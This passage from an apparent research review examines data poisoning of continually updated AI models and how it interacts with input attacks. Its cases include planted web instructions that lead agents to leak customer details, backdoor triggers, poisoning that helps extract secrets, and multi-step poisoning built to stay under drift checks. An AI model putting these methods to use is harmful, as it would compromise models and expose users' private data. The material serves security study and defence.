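Theoretical work seems at first to contradict the weak effect of dilution. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds preference pairs must add more of them in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Their own paper studies an attacker who reverses existing judgements, in a simplified version of DPO where the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. To move the model exactly to a chosen set of target weights, the attacker must reverse at least

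$$|F| \geq \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

judgements. The vector g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the target weights, and its length shows how strongly training on the clean data would pull the model away from them. Reversing one judgement changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs enough reversals to cancel the whole pull.

In this simplified model, a clean comparison adds to the pull only if the attacker's change affects how the model ranks that pair of answers, so comparisons on unrelated subjects add nothing. The amount of poison required can therefore grow with the number of clean comparisons on the attacker's subject, but stay almost constant when the developer adds comparisons on other subjects. The MIT test added only general feedback.

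This implies that a common task for the coding assistant, such as opening a file, should be hard to poison, because thousands of programmers rate suggestions for it every month. Suggestions about a rarely used software library would be easier to poison. Honest users can reward the right answer, but they have few chances to reject a planted one if the current model almost never gives it. Nobody has yet measured how many honest ratings on a subject it takes to cancel an attacker's ratings on it.

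### Web pages in an agent's training record

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel and opens a page containing a hidden instruction to send the customer's details elsewhere. If the agent follows the instruction, the prompt injection has already done harm. If the developer then fine-tunes the next checkpoint on a record of that session, the model trains on an example in which sending private details was the correct behavior.

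When developers fine-tune an agent on recorded sessions, they usually train it to reproduce its own actions and treat the pages it read as context. As with ratings, the attacker therefore needs the model itself to produce the harmful output it will be trained on. A hidden instruction that the agent ignored may do no damage, or may even provide a useful example of good behaviour.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this kind of attack in the laboratory. They considered three ways in:

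- The attacker controls some of the recorded sessions and puts the malicious actions in directly.
- The attacker plants instructions in web pages or tools that an agent uses while the developer is collecting sessions.
- The attacker supplies a base model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean sessions.

Poisoning as little as 2% of the sessions was enough to plant a backdoor that made the agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers report that agents were vulnerable through all three routes.

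The second route is the only one open to an outsider who can do no more than publish a page, and for that person 2% is a demanding target. The share of poisoned sessions is roughly

$$q = v \times o,$$

where v is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the page and o is the share of those visits on which it obeys. If the agent obeys on one visit in five, the page must appear in 10% of all sessions to reach 2%. Hardly any page on the open web is that popular. The target is more realistic if the developer collects sessions on a small set of shopping sites, or if the attacker can post the same review or comment on many pages.

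Developers often keep only sessions in which the agent completed its task, which can remove some of the poison. This check will reject a session in which the agent abandons a hotel booking to follow a hidden instruction, but it will accept one in which the agent leaks the customer's details and then books the right room, unless the developer also examines the agent's steps. A user who sees only the confirmed booking might give that session a thumbs up.

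Newer work on agents gives mixed evidence on whether examples of bad actions have a lasting effect. In *Agentic Backdoors*, imitation conversations planted in pretraining had little effect after clean fine-tuning. Recorded sessions resemble those conversations, but an attacker who poisons the records used for fine-tuning acts later, when less clean training may follow. In *Malice in Agentland*, the third route produced a backdoor that survived fine-tuning on clean sessions.

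These experiments don't show that any company has trained a released agent on a planted page. It is also unclear whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned sessions, which was 2% in the laboratory, or on their absolute number.

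## What do threat models that assume a fixed model leave out?

When an agent obeys a hidden instruction on a web page and its developer later trains on that session, the same page attacks the current checkpoint through its input and the next checkpoint through its training data. A fixed-model threat model covers only the first attack. Analysts can cover some of what it omits by studying poisoning separately, but two separate studies can still miss an attacker who plans the poison and the later inputs together. Such an attacker can succeed even when neither method would work alone.

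### Three attackers

Suppose an attacker wants the coding assistant to suggest weak encryption. Let A(x, θ) be the chance that a model with weights θ does so on input x. X is the set of inputs the attacker can send or arrange for someone else to send. P contains every set of poisoned data the attacker could get into the next training run, including the empty set ∅ (no poison). Training on data that include the poison p produces the weights θ(p).

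An input attacker takes the clean weights as given and looks for the input that works best:

$$V_{\mathrm{input}} = \max_{x \in X} A(x, \theta(\varnothing)).$$

Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit this description, and a fixed-model threat model contains no other problem.

A poisoning attacker chooses p once, before a single training run, and then does nothing more. Later a programmer sends an ordinary request, x₀:

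$$V_{\mathrm{poison}} = \max_{p \in P} A(x_0, \theta(p)).$$

A combined attacker chooses both:

$$V_{\mathrm{both}} = \max_{p \in P,\; x \in X} A(x, \theta(p)).$$

The combined attacker can always decide not to poison, which leaves the input attacker's problem, or leave the ordinary request alone, which leaves the poisoning attacker's. So the combined attacker can do at least as well as either:

$$V_{\mathrm{both}} \geq \max(V_{\mathrm{input}}, V_{\mathrm{poison}}).$$

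A limited budget doesn't change this, because the attacker can still spend all of it on one method.

The combined attacker does strictly better whenever some pairing of poison and input beats the best that either method can achieve alone. That won't happen if jailbreaks already work every time, if filters remove all the poison, or if the attacker has no influence over what the assistant reads. Training involves chance, so A is an average over possible training runs. An attacker who can examine the finished checkpoint before choosing an input does at least as well as one who must choose in advance.

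### The premises, applied to the coding assistant

A fixed-model analysis assumes that the weights the testers examined are the ones in use. Suppose a security team spends the first three weeks of March attacking the March checkpoint and publishes its results in the fourth. Those results apply to the product for about a week, because in April the developer releases a checkpoint trained on March's threads and ratings, which nobody has attacked yet. Cursor said in March 2026 that it could replace Composer as often as every five hours. At that rate, it would replace the model more than 30 times during a week-long test.

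The analysis also assumes that inputs do not change the model. This holds within a conversation, because ordinary use does not change the weights, but it can fail over a month because prompts, code and ratings may become training data. The testers' own attacks may also become training data if the testers use ordinary accounts with data sharing switched on. The next checkpoint could then learn to refuse those exact prompts and score better on the same test without becoming safer against new attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn of a similar problem with public benchmarks, which models may memorise.

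The last premise is that separate teams can assess attacks on training and attacks on use. The table below gives invented figures for how often the assistant suggests insecure code. The trigger is a harmless-looking project name.

| | Ordinary request | Request containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 2% | 3% |
| Poisoned weights | 2% | 90% |

The team that sends hostile inputs to a clean model finds that the project name adds one percentage point. The team that poisons the model and sends ordinary requests finds no effect. If they add their results together, they predict a rate of 3%, when the real figure is 90%. The size of their mistake is the interaction between the two methods:

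$$I = A(x,\theta(p)) - A(x,\theta(\varnothing)) - A(x_0,\theta(p)) + A(x_0,\theta(\varnothing)).$$

The interaction here is 90 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 87 points. If it were zero, the combined attack could still beat each method alone, but the teams could predict its success by adding their separate results. When the interaction is large and positive, those separate results greatly underestimate the combined attack.

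The table describes a backdoor, which is the simplest combined attack. The trigger has almost no effect until the model has trained on the poison, and the poison has no visible effect until the trigger appears in an input. The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger. In *You Autocomplete Me*, programmers working on the targeted project supplied it, though the attacker had chosen it when writing the poison.

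### Changing the picture and the model together

The interaction can also be large for attacks that work to some extent on their own. In laboratory experiments on image classifiers, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who wants a particular picture to receive a particular wrong label. The attacker can alter the picture, at the risk that somebody notices, or alter the model, at the risk of damaging its answers on other pictures. The paper combines the two in one problem:

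$$\min_{D(\theta)\leq\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert x-x_i\rVert\leq\epsilon} L(x,t_i,\theta).$$

The attacker targets n pictures. For target x_i, the loss L is small when a model with weights θ gives the altered picture x the attacker's chosen label t_i. The altered picture may differ from x_i by at most ε. D(θ) measures how much the altered model's answers on other pictures differ from the original model's, and the attacker allows a difference of at most δ. Setting δ to zero gives an ordinary attack on a fixed model, and setting ε to zero gives pure poisoning. Using the same alteration and label for every target picture gives a backdoor.

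The researchers found an approximate solution by alternating between two steps. They adjusted the picture to suit the current model, then retrained the model on its original data mixed with copies of the adjusted picture. They repeated this until the results settled, usually in fewer than 20 rounds. This attacker controls the retraining and then supplies the finished model to the victim. A person posting on a forum has far less power, but a company that builds on somebody else's weights does face a supplier with this much control.

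Pang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures from each of four datasets: CIFAR10 (small pictures of everyday things), a 20-class part of ImageNet, skin lesions from a cancer-screening competition, and German traffic signs. They used the ResNet101 network for the skin lesions and the smaller ResNet18 for the rest. They describe the results as "mutual reinforcement", which they divide into two effects.

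One omission is leverage, where an attacker who both poisons the model and alters the input can accept a little more of one drawback to greatly reduce another. For traffic signs, the attacker changed the picture only about 5% as much as an input-only attack would have required, and this avoided nearly half the damage that pure poisoning did to other pictures. The absolute reduction was small, because pure poisoning had lowered the model's accuracy on traffic signs by only 0.27%. It had lowered accuracy on ImageNet pictures by 3.83%, so there was more damage to avoid.

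The paper explains leverage geometrically. Picture the boundary between two labels as a flat surface with the target just on the wrong side for the attacker. Poisoning has to push a bulge out of the surface until it covers the target, and every other picture inside the bulge changes label too. Moving the target towards the surface means that the bulge can be shorter. For a shallow bulge of height h in d dimensions, the formula in the paper makes the volume roughly proportional to

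$$h^{(d+1)/2}.$$

Reducing the height by 5% removes about 7% of the bulge in two dimensions, but about 73% in 50 dimensions. Real decision boundaries are not spheres, so these figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The other effect, amplification, makes the attack more successful. For the skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited each method to a fifth of the alteration it would have needed alone. The model's average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when only the picture was changed and about 0.4 when only the model was changed. Changing both raised it to more than 0.8, which exceeds the 0.65 sum of the separate figures. The researchers attribute the difference to planning the two alterations jointly.

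In their most useful test for a security team, they hardened the poisoned models with adversarial training, which trains a model on hostile inputs, and then attacked the models again. On the skin-lesion model, a standard input attack succeeded less than 40% of the time even at its maximum strength. The input prepared together with the poison succeeded nearly 80% of the time, although its permitted change was 30 times smaller. A team that tested only with standard attacks would have reported that the hardening worked.

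The detection results are less worrying than they first look. On ImageNet, when the attacker relied more on changing the input, a detector for odd inputs caught 53% of attacks instead of 17%, while a detector for odd models caught 44% instead of 63%. Pang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can balance changes to the input and the model to avoid both detectors. But if the detectors make their mistakes independently, a defender who runs both would catch about 69% of attacks that leave the pictures unaltered and 74% of attacks that change both the picture and the model.

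The researchers also improved an existing backdoor attack, TrojanNN, which chooses its trigger and retrains the model in separate steps. Planning these steps jointly raised the success rate by 39 percentage points for one trigger size and transparency on traffic signs. Merging two backdoor detectors improved detection of the new version only slightly.

All of this evidence is from image classifiers and assumes an attacker who can inspect and retrain the model. It shows that separate tests can badly underestimate a combined attack, but not by how much when an outsider attacks a language model.

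### Using poison to extract secrets

Poisoning can also make it easier to find out what other people contributed to the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers much closer to ordinary contributors, who add data once, take no other part in training and can only query the finished model.

The paper defines privacy as a guessing game. A challenger adds one secret record to a dataset and trains a model on the dataset, and the attacker queries the model and guesses the record. In the new version, the attacker can also add poisoned data before training. The attacker can choose to add none, so the new game includes the old one, just as the combined attacker can do everything the input attacker can.

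Poisoning can turn a privacy attack that would otherwise fail into one that is certain to succeed. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar ones. Suppose k is 3 and an attacker with a copy of a patient's record wants to know whether it is in the training data, since taking part in a medical study can reveal a diagnosis. The attacker adds three records: a copy with the correct label, a copy with the wrong label, and an almost identical record with the wrong label. If the patient's own record is there, the three closest matches are the three exact copies, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the attacker's three records decide the vote and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell from one query whether the patient's record is in the training data, provided that no other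 patient's record is just as similar.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that for some records, an attacker who only queries the clean model can do no better than chance at guessing whether the record is in the training data. An attacker who poisons the data but never queries the model learns nothing either. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, an attacker using either method alone guesses correctly 50% of the time, and an attacker using both guesses correctly 100% of the time.

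Neural networks behave less neatly, but mislabelled copies helped the attacker there too. In laboratory tests on CIFAR-10 pictures, eight copies raised the share of training pictures that the attacker identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Poisoning helped most with the pictures that were hardest to identify without it. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the rate from 0.1% to 43%. An audit of the clean model would have listed these pictures among the safest.

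The researchers also trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens from Wikipedia, after inserting a secret, a random six-digit number, following a passage of 125 tokens. They ranked all million possible numbers by how strongly the model seemed to favour each. Without poison, half of the secrets appeared within the first 9,018 guesses. With 64 poisoned insertions, half appeared within the first 230, but this required the attacker to choose the passage preceding the number as well as add poisoned copies of it. When the attacker knew the passage but could not choose it, the average reduction was much smaller, equivalent to dividing the number of guesses by about 3.5. Poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret.

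*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) applies the idea to newer language models. The attacker knows the layout of a form but not the private number that a particular person entered in it. The attacker adds copies of the form with made-up numbers to the training data and arranges for training to make those numbers less likely, while the victim's own data make the real number more likely. The real number then stands out among alternatives that the model has learned to avoid, so the model memorises it and may produce it when the attacker later enters the rest of the form.

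In the strongest version, the attacker changes the training procedure so that it makes the model less likely to produce the made-up numbers. Al Mamun and colleagues report that this extracted up to 100% of secrets from language models and up to 90% from models that handle both pictures and text. An ordinary contributor can't change the procedure, and normal training on a made-up number would make the model more likely to produce it. The data-only version therefore puts specially computed tokens before each form, so that normal training has nearly the opposite effect. It extracted up to 86% of secrets from language models and 83% from models that also handle pictures.

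These are maximum rates from laboratory experiments, and the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. If the computed tokens look unlike ordinary prose, rewriting the training text might also remove them. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web text before training, most odd triggers disappeared. Nobody appears to have demonstrated either privacy attack on a commercial chatbot.

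The two papers differ on differential privacy, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to prevent their attack. Al Mamun and colleagues found that it stopped the poisoned model from printing the secret number, but they could still recover it by comparing the model's loss on many candidates. That requires access to loss values, which a normal chat window does not provide. Adding more noise stopped this attack too but made the model considerably less useful, so the disagreement is partly about how much noise a developer can add while keeping the model useful enough.

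These results point to a risk for the coding assistant that neither security team was looking for. If the developer trains on private code, another user's contributions could make a password in that code easier to extract. A team that checks whether poison makes suggestions worse would miss this, and a team that tries to extract secrets from an unpoisoned model would underestimate the risk.

### What the standard frameworks cover

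The main security frameworks all include poisoning, so they don't assume models stay fixed. They are less helpful on how poisoning affects the success of other attacks.

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by several features, including the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and the stage at which the attack happens. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, altered inputs and privacy attacks in the deployment stage, and backdoors in both. In discussing privacy, they also report that poisoning can help an attacker infer general properties of the training data. For generative models, their index lists backdoor poisoning under both privacy and integrity. The taxonomy therefore records some combinations of attacks, but it gives no way to calculate their effect.

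The OWASP entry on poisoning, LLM04:2025, covers pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (turning text into numbers for search), and warns that backdoors are hard to test for. It defines data poisoning as an integrity attack because poisoning makes predictions less accurate. *Truth Serum* shows that this definition is too narrow, because its attacker uses poisoning to learn private facts. The entry separately lists the risk that users accidentally add sensitive information to training data, but it doesn't say that a poisoner could make that information easier to extract. A team working through the OWASP list would have to connect LLM04 with LLM02, the entry on disclosure of sensitive information.

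MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems. Its case studies describe attacks step by step, so they can include poisoning followed by a trigger, but they don't measure how much one step helps another. The case study on Tay has "poisoning" in its title, although the public evidence doesn't show whether Tay's weights ever changed.

The June 2026 lifecycle survey comes closest to addressing the problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide attacks among eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, but say that many real attacks combine several techniques and that defences rarely work together as well as they do alone. They ask researchers to test combinations of defences instead of single ones. In one of their examples, a malicious document is retrieved, biases a summary, triggers a tool and then hides the evidence in a report. Every step happens while the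 model is in use, and the weights never change. They discuss poisoned training data at length elsewhere, but give no example in which training makes a later input more effective.

The frameworks are still useful for planning. A team can take the attacks they list, pair each training attack with each input attack, and ask whether the poisoning would make the input attack more effective. Five training attacks and six input attacks give only 30 pairs, and many will be impossible for a particular product. The team still has to measure the effects of the remaining pairs.

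### The case for testing a fixed model

Fixed-model tests are easier to run and repeat than tests under a more complete threat model. Anyone with the same checkpoint and settings can rerun a test and check the result. Testing a poisoning attack properly means training new models, often many of them. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models for their main image experiments, and Souly and colleagues trained 72 to study one kind of backdoor. Few outside testers could train a large commercial model even once.

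The assumption of fixed weights is also correct for some customers. Companies that sell access to models often let customers pin a dated version so that updates don't disrupt their software. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when to replace the weights. For these customers, a careful test of one checkpoint may remain useful for months, though any backdoor already in the checkpoint also remains.

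There is a stronger argument, which applies even to a poisoned model. Once training has finished, the poison can do harm only through the weights it produced. If a team tests those exact weights on every possible input, it will find any backdoor, however it got there. In symbols, the team needs only

$$\max_{x \in X} A(x, \theta_t),$$

where θ_t are the weights of the deployed checkpoint. It doesn't need to know what poison the attacker used.

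This is right in principle, but nobody can test every input. If a trigger is three words in a particular order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Testers search a much smaller set, usually with methods that have found weaknesses in other models, while an attacker who planted the trigger already knows it. Limited search explains the result on the hardened skin-lesion model, where the weights were fixed and available during the test but a standard search missed the input that worked best.

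Fixed-model testing is therefore a sound way to study one checkpoint and a necessary part of studying an updated system. But the worst result found on a few inputs may not be the worst over all inputs, and it may not hold for weights that nobody tested.

### How long a robustness score lasts

A robustness score usually measures how often a set of attacks succeeded. It is evidence about one checkpoint with the instructions, tools and filters used in the test. For the coding assistant, a careful statement might be: "On 10 March, none of 1,000 attack prompts made the March checkpoint suggest insecure code."

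If testers drew those prompts at random from a larger collection, the result can be used to estimate the success rate across that collection. With no successes in n independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and needs only one that works, which may be outside the collection, so the score puts no upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

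An update ends the score's direct application, because the next checkpoint has different weights. The old result would carry over if the developer could show that the update changed A by no more than a small amount η on every input:

$$|A(x,\theta_{t+1}) - A(x,\theta_t)| \leq \eta \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

The worst case could then rise by at most η. In practice, developers compare the two checkpoints on a sample of inputs, and a backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary inputs. April's checkpoint could give the same answers as March's on all 1,000 test prompts and still contain a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

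A score can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. The developer may give the assistant a new tool, rewrite its standing instructions or loosen a filter. For this reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend recording the version of every security evaluation and repeatedly testing closed models, whose behaviour can change without notice. A researcher may also publish a better attack, which leaves the March result true but makes it a poor guide to present risk.

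The developer of the assistant with monthly updates should therefore repeat its tests on each checkpoint before release, and add test inputs that the month's new data might have turned into triggers. A customer who has pinned the March version can keep using the March score after the April release, as long as the surrounding system hasn't changed and nobody has found a stronger attack.

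## What changes when the model is updated again and again?

In the combined attacks described so far, the attacker poisons one training run and then exploits the finished model. When the coding assistant gets a new checkpoint every month, the attacker can test each one, just as the developer can, and see how well the poison from March worked before writing April's.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, contrast two kinds of poisoner. A static one corrupts a dataset before training starts. A dynamic one watches the model learn and changes the poison in response. In an update loop, a dynamic attacker observes each new checkpoint and adapts the next poison to it. If p_t is the poison in round t, the loop becomes

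$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_t,\, D(t) \cup p_t), \qquad p_t = \pi_t(\theta_t),$$

where π_t is the attacker's rule for turning an observed checkpoint into new poison. A static attacker writes the whole list p_0, p_1, p_2 and so on in advance. A dynamic attacker could follow the same list and ignore the checkpoints, and so can do at least as well.

In Bose and colleagues' mathematical model, each new piece of data comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and from honest users otherwise. The attacker wants the highest average harm over all checkpoints, so a brief success matters less than a lasting one. The best strategy depends only on the current weights, because the next weights depend only on the current ones and the new data. Bose and colleagues assume the attacker can see the weights exactly, which they admit may seem unrealistic, because they want to bound the worst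 case. Someone attacking the coding assistant from outside would see only its suggestions.

### What repetition gives an attacker

One advantage that repeated updates give an attacker is feedback. For example, an attacker might know four ways to phrase a poisoned thread, only one of which works, and be able to post enough threads to try one phrasing a month. With a single training run, the attacker has a 25% chance of choosing the right phrasing. If the model is updated monthly, they can test each new checkpoint and switch phrasings if the last one failed, so they will find the right one by the fourth month.

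Real feedback would be noisier. The attacker would need to send roughly 600 requests to each checkpoint to tell a 5% rate of insecure suggestions from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence. The developer may also change other things in the same update, or train on a post months after collecting it, so the attacker can't be sure what caused a change. An update loop that takes a few hours, like Cursor's, gives much clearer feedback than a yearly release.

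The attacker can also add more poison after later training has weakened the effect of the first batch. Souly and colleagues found that extensive clean training doesn't protect a model from late poison. They took three checkpoints of the same Pythia model, the last of which had seen about four times as much clean data as the first, and trained each on ten batches of pure poison. The backdoor worked equally well in all three. An attacker who arrives after 50 clean updates may therefore be no worse off than one who was there at the start, although no outsider could fill whole batches with poison as the experiment did.

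An attacker may not need new posts to replenish the poison. If a developer retrains from scratch on everything it has collected, the training set includes the old poisoned documents along with any new ones. An attacker who adds 50 a month reaches 250 in five months. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, the clean data collected in the meantime won't cancel out their effect.

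Repeated updates also let an attacker divide a large change into small ones that each look harmless. In the 2006 model of a detector that retrains on what it accepts, an attacker who took longer needed fewer hostile points. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found in experiments that attacks planned around the order of the data did significantly better than attacks that ignored it. The paper left neural networks to future work.

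### A check that never fires

Suppose that each month's poison adds 10 percentage points to the coding assistant's rate of insecure suggestions, and that half of the earlier effect survives each month's training. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that effects add linearly. If s_t is the rise above the original model after t rounds, then

$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + 10, \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

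| Round | Rise over the original model | Rise over the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 1.25 |

The level approaches 20 points, where each month's training removes exactly as much as the new poison adds. A developer who rejects a checkpoint only if it is more than 12 points worse than the previous one will never reject any. If the developer instead compares each checkpoint with the original model, using the same limit, they will reject the one from round two.

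That second check limits the damage but doesn't remove it. After rejecting the round-two checkpoint, the developer is still using the round-one checkpoint, with its 10 extra points. An attacker who adds only 6 points a month would approach a total of 12 extra points and never cross the limit.

The result depends heavily on how much of the earlier effect survives each update. If 90% survives, the same monthly dose pushes the total effect past 50 points in round seven and towards 100, though no single update raises it by more than 10. A dynamic attacker can also increase the dose to make up for what fades. If half survives, raising the total by 12 points every month takes it to 96 after eight months, but the eighth dose has to be worth 54 points.

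Real effects may not add up like this. In Souly's pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so a small dose might have no lasting effect for the next one to add to. Both checks also depend on the developer measuring the right behaviour. If the insecure code appears only after a trigger that isn't in the tests, neither check will show a rise.

Comparing the assistant with its first checkpoint also has a drawback. The developer updates the assistant to change it, so after a year the differences will include many improvements.

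### Preparing the model for a later round

The steps in that example all do the same kind of harm. Earlier rounds can instead prepare the model so that a later one does far more damage. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) explains the idea with a standard approximation. Let L be the model's loss on honest test examples, β the size of a training step and g the gradient of the loss on the final poisoned batch. After that step,

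$$L(\theta_T - \beta g) \approx L(\theta_T) - \beta\,\nabla L(\theta_T)^{\top} g.$$

The attacker wants the last product to be as negative as possible, so that learning from the final batch undoes what the model would learn from clean examples. An attacker who poisons only this batch can choose g but not the model's existing weights θ_T. An accumulative attacker also uses the earlier rounds to move the model to weights at which the final step will do the most harm.

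According to *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), spreading the attack over many rounds avoids conspicuous changes to the data, and the final batch can then cause a severe drop in performance in one step. This is a serious problem for a system that deploys each update immediately, but a developer who tests each checkpoint before release would probably notice the drop and reject the last update. The attacker must also alter successive batches of training data, which is much harder than posting on a forum.

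An attacker needs only ordinary messages if a language model updates its weights during the conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tested this in the laboratory with an attack that uses only chat queries. The attack succeeded more often when the model trained on the conversation than in matched sessions with fixed weights. Most of the increase disappeared when the model answered the same queries but trained on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same topic, so the increase came mainly from training on the attacker's words. The commercial training loops that companies have described don't update a model mid-conversation.

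### Two stages, one backdoor

The coding assistant's monthly update trains on forum threads and ratings, so an attacker could poison both. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) tested this kind of attack in the laboratory on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added an ordinary-sounding sentence to the request as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They then tuned each model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using either DPO or a reward model whose scores guided proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. To poison a pair, they added the same trigger and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

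Clean preference tuning by either method brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in every model. With PPO, poisoning only the reward model's data failed, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned. But when the researchers poisoned 2% of the refusals and 5% of the pairs, the attack succeeded in the larger models. The attack failed on Qwen 1.7B even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

The paper is inconsistent about one set of PPO results, because a caption attributes them to Qwen 1.7B, which the text calls entirely resistant. Separate results for Llama 8B support the main finding, since the trigger made that model's answers measurably more harmful only when both stages contained poison.

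A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so a corrupted reward model has nothing harmful to reward if the model always refuses. If earlier poison leaves even a small tendency to comply when the trigger appears, the corrupted scores can strengthen that tendency. For the same reason, users who tried to plant false facts through ratings first had to get the model to state them.

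The DPO results are less striking. The researchers say that dividing a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages works better than using it all in one. But the first stage's percentage is a share of 4,500 refusals, while the second's is a share of the preference pairs. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, so the last column below assumes 40,000, purely for illustration.

| Refusals poisoned | Pairs poisoned | Success rate, Qwen 1.7B | Poisoned examples, if there are 40,000 pairs |
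|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% | 180 |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% | 600 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 423 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | 290 |

With N preference pairs, the divided attack uses about 23 + 0.01N poisoned examples, while the attack on preferences alone uses 0.015N. The divided attack therefore needs fewer examples when N is above about 4,500. If the preference set was larger than that, the paper's conclusion still holds and is somewhat stronger.

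Another comparison is less reliable. The paper says the attack in the last row had a larger total budget than the divided attack in the row above, but a lower success rate. If there were more than about 13,500 pairs, the last row used fewer poisoned examples, so its lower success rate is unsurprising.

The paper also claims that each attack looks negligible on its own, which it calls the "single-attacker illusion". The PPO results fit this claim, but under DPO, poisoning preferences alone had a 92.8% success rate. A developer who tested that stage with the trigger would almost certainly notice the attack.

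Two further tests found limits to repeated poisoning. When the researchers put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the later poison could not revive the original backdoor. When two attackers used different triggers, their attacks didn't add to each other, and the later attacker's poison dominated if a prompt contained both triggers. In the main results, where the two stages of poisoning reinforced each other, both stages used the same trigger.

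The researchers fixed all the poison in advance, so they tested a static attack on successive stages of one development process. They showed that poison from an earlier stage can affect the model later even when tests in between find almost nothing. They didn't measure how much more an attacker would gain by watching the model and adapting.

### When can a model recover?

If poisoned data keeps arriving, a learner's error may or may not still shrink to zero as the updates continue. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, look for conditions under which it does. They study learners that fit each new dataset with a penalty for moving away from their previous weights. The larger the penalty, the less the new data changes the weights.

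Their results depend on three features of the attack:

- An attack is frequent if the attacker poisons a constant share of the updates, and infrequent if they poison only a fixed number, however long learning continues.
- It is unbounded if the permitted size of each change to the data grows at least in proportion to the total number of updates, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average out to zero, like noise.

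| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |
| Infrequent | Bounded or unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check on updates |

The proof for frequent, shifted attacks needs only a model with one weight. Let w_t be its value after update t, and suppose that it should learn some true value. At each update, the model keeps a share c_t of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to the data every time. If m_t is the average error after update t, then

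$$m_T = \Delta + \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)(m_0 - \Delta).$$

The product measures how much of the starting point remains. If it doesn't shrink to zero, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attack. If it does, the updates that remove the initial error also introduce the attacker's, and the total error approaches Δ. For example, let the true value be 10, the starting value 0 and c_t one half, and let the attacker add 2 to the value the model learns from at each update. The model moves to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and approaches 12.

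Noise is easier to tolerate because averaging over T equally weighted updates divides the variance of independent noise by T. To keep the error from disappearing, an attacker must add variance that grows at least as fast as T, which explains the second row of the table.

The attacker in the proof poisons every update, and the proof shows only that no penalty can guarantee success in all such problems. It doesn't show that an attacker who controls a small share of the data within each update would win, and it doesn't cover a developer who can check the data against a trusted source.

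That outside source matters because a shift in the data caused by poisoning can look exactly like one caused by a real change in the world. If programmers on several forums suddenly start recommending a new encryption library, the old one may have a newly discovered flaw, or one person may be running all the accounts. The coding assistant should follow the advice in the first case and ignore it in the second. If the attacker imitates honest threads well enough, the two cases can't be told apart from the data alone, and someone has to examine the library.

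### Checking two updates together

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose looking for unusual movements of the weights. A large movement is ambiguous, though. It could mean that the latest data contain poison, or that honest data are pulling a previously poisoned model back to where it should be. Their check compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. For a single weight and a constant c, their score reduces to

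$$d_t = \frac{\left|(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2})\right|}{1-c} = |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where z_t is the value in the data at update t.

Suppose c is one half, the model's weight starts at the correct value of 10, and five updates bring data values of 10, 10, 20 (poisoned), 10 and 10. If the developer keeps every update, the weight goes to 10, 10, 15, 12.5 and 11.25. It is still changing at the last update, even though neither of the last two datasets is poisoned. The scores from the second update onwards are 0, 10, 10 and 0, so they return to normal as soon as the poisoned dataset is no longer one of the two being compared.

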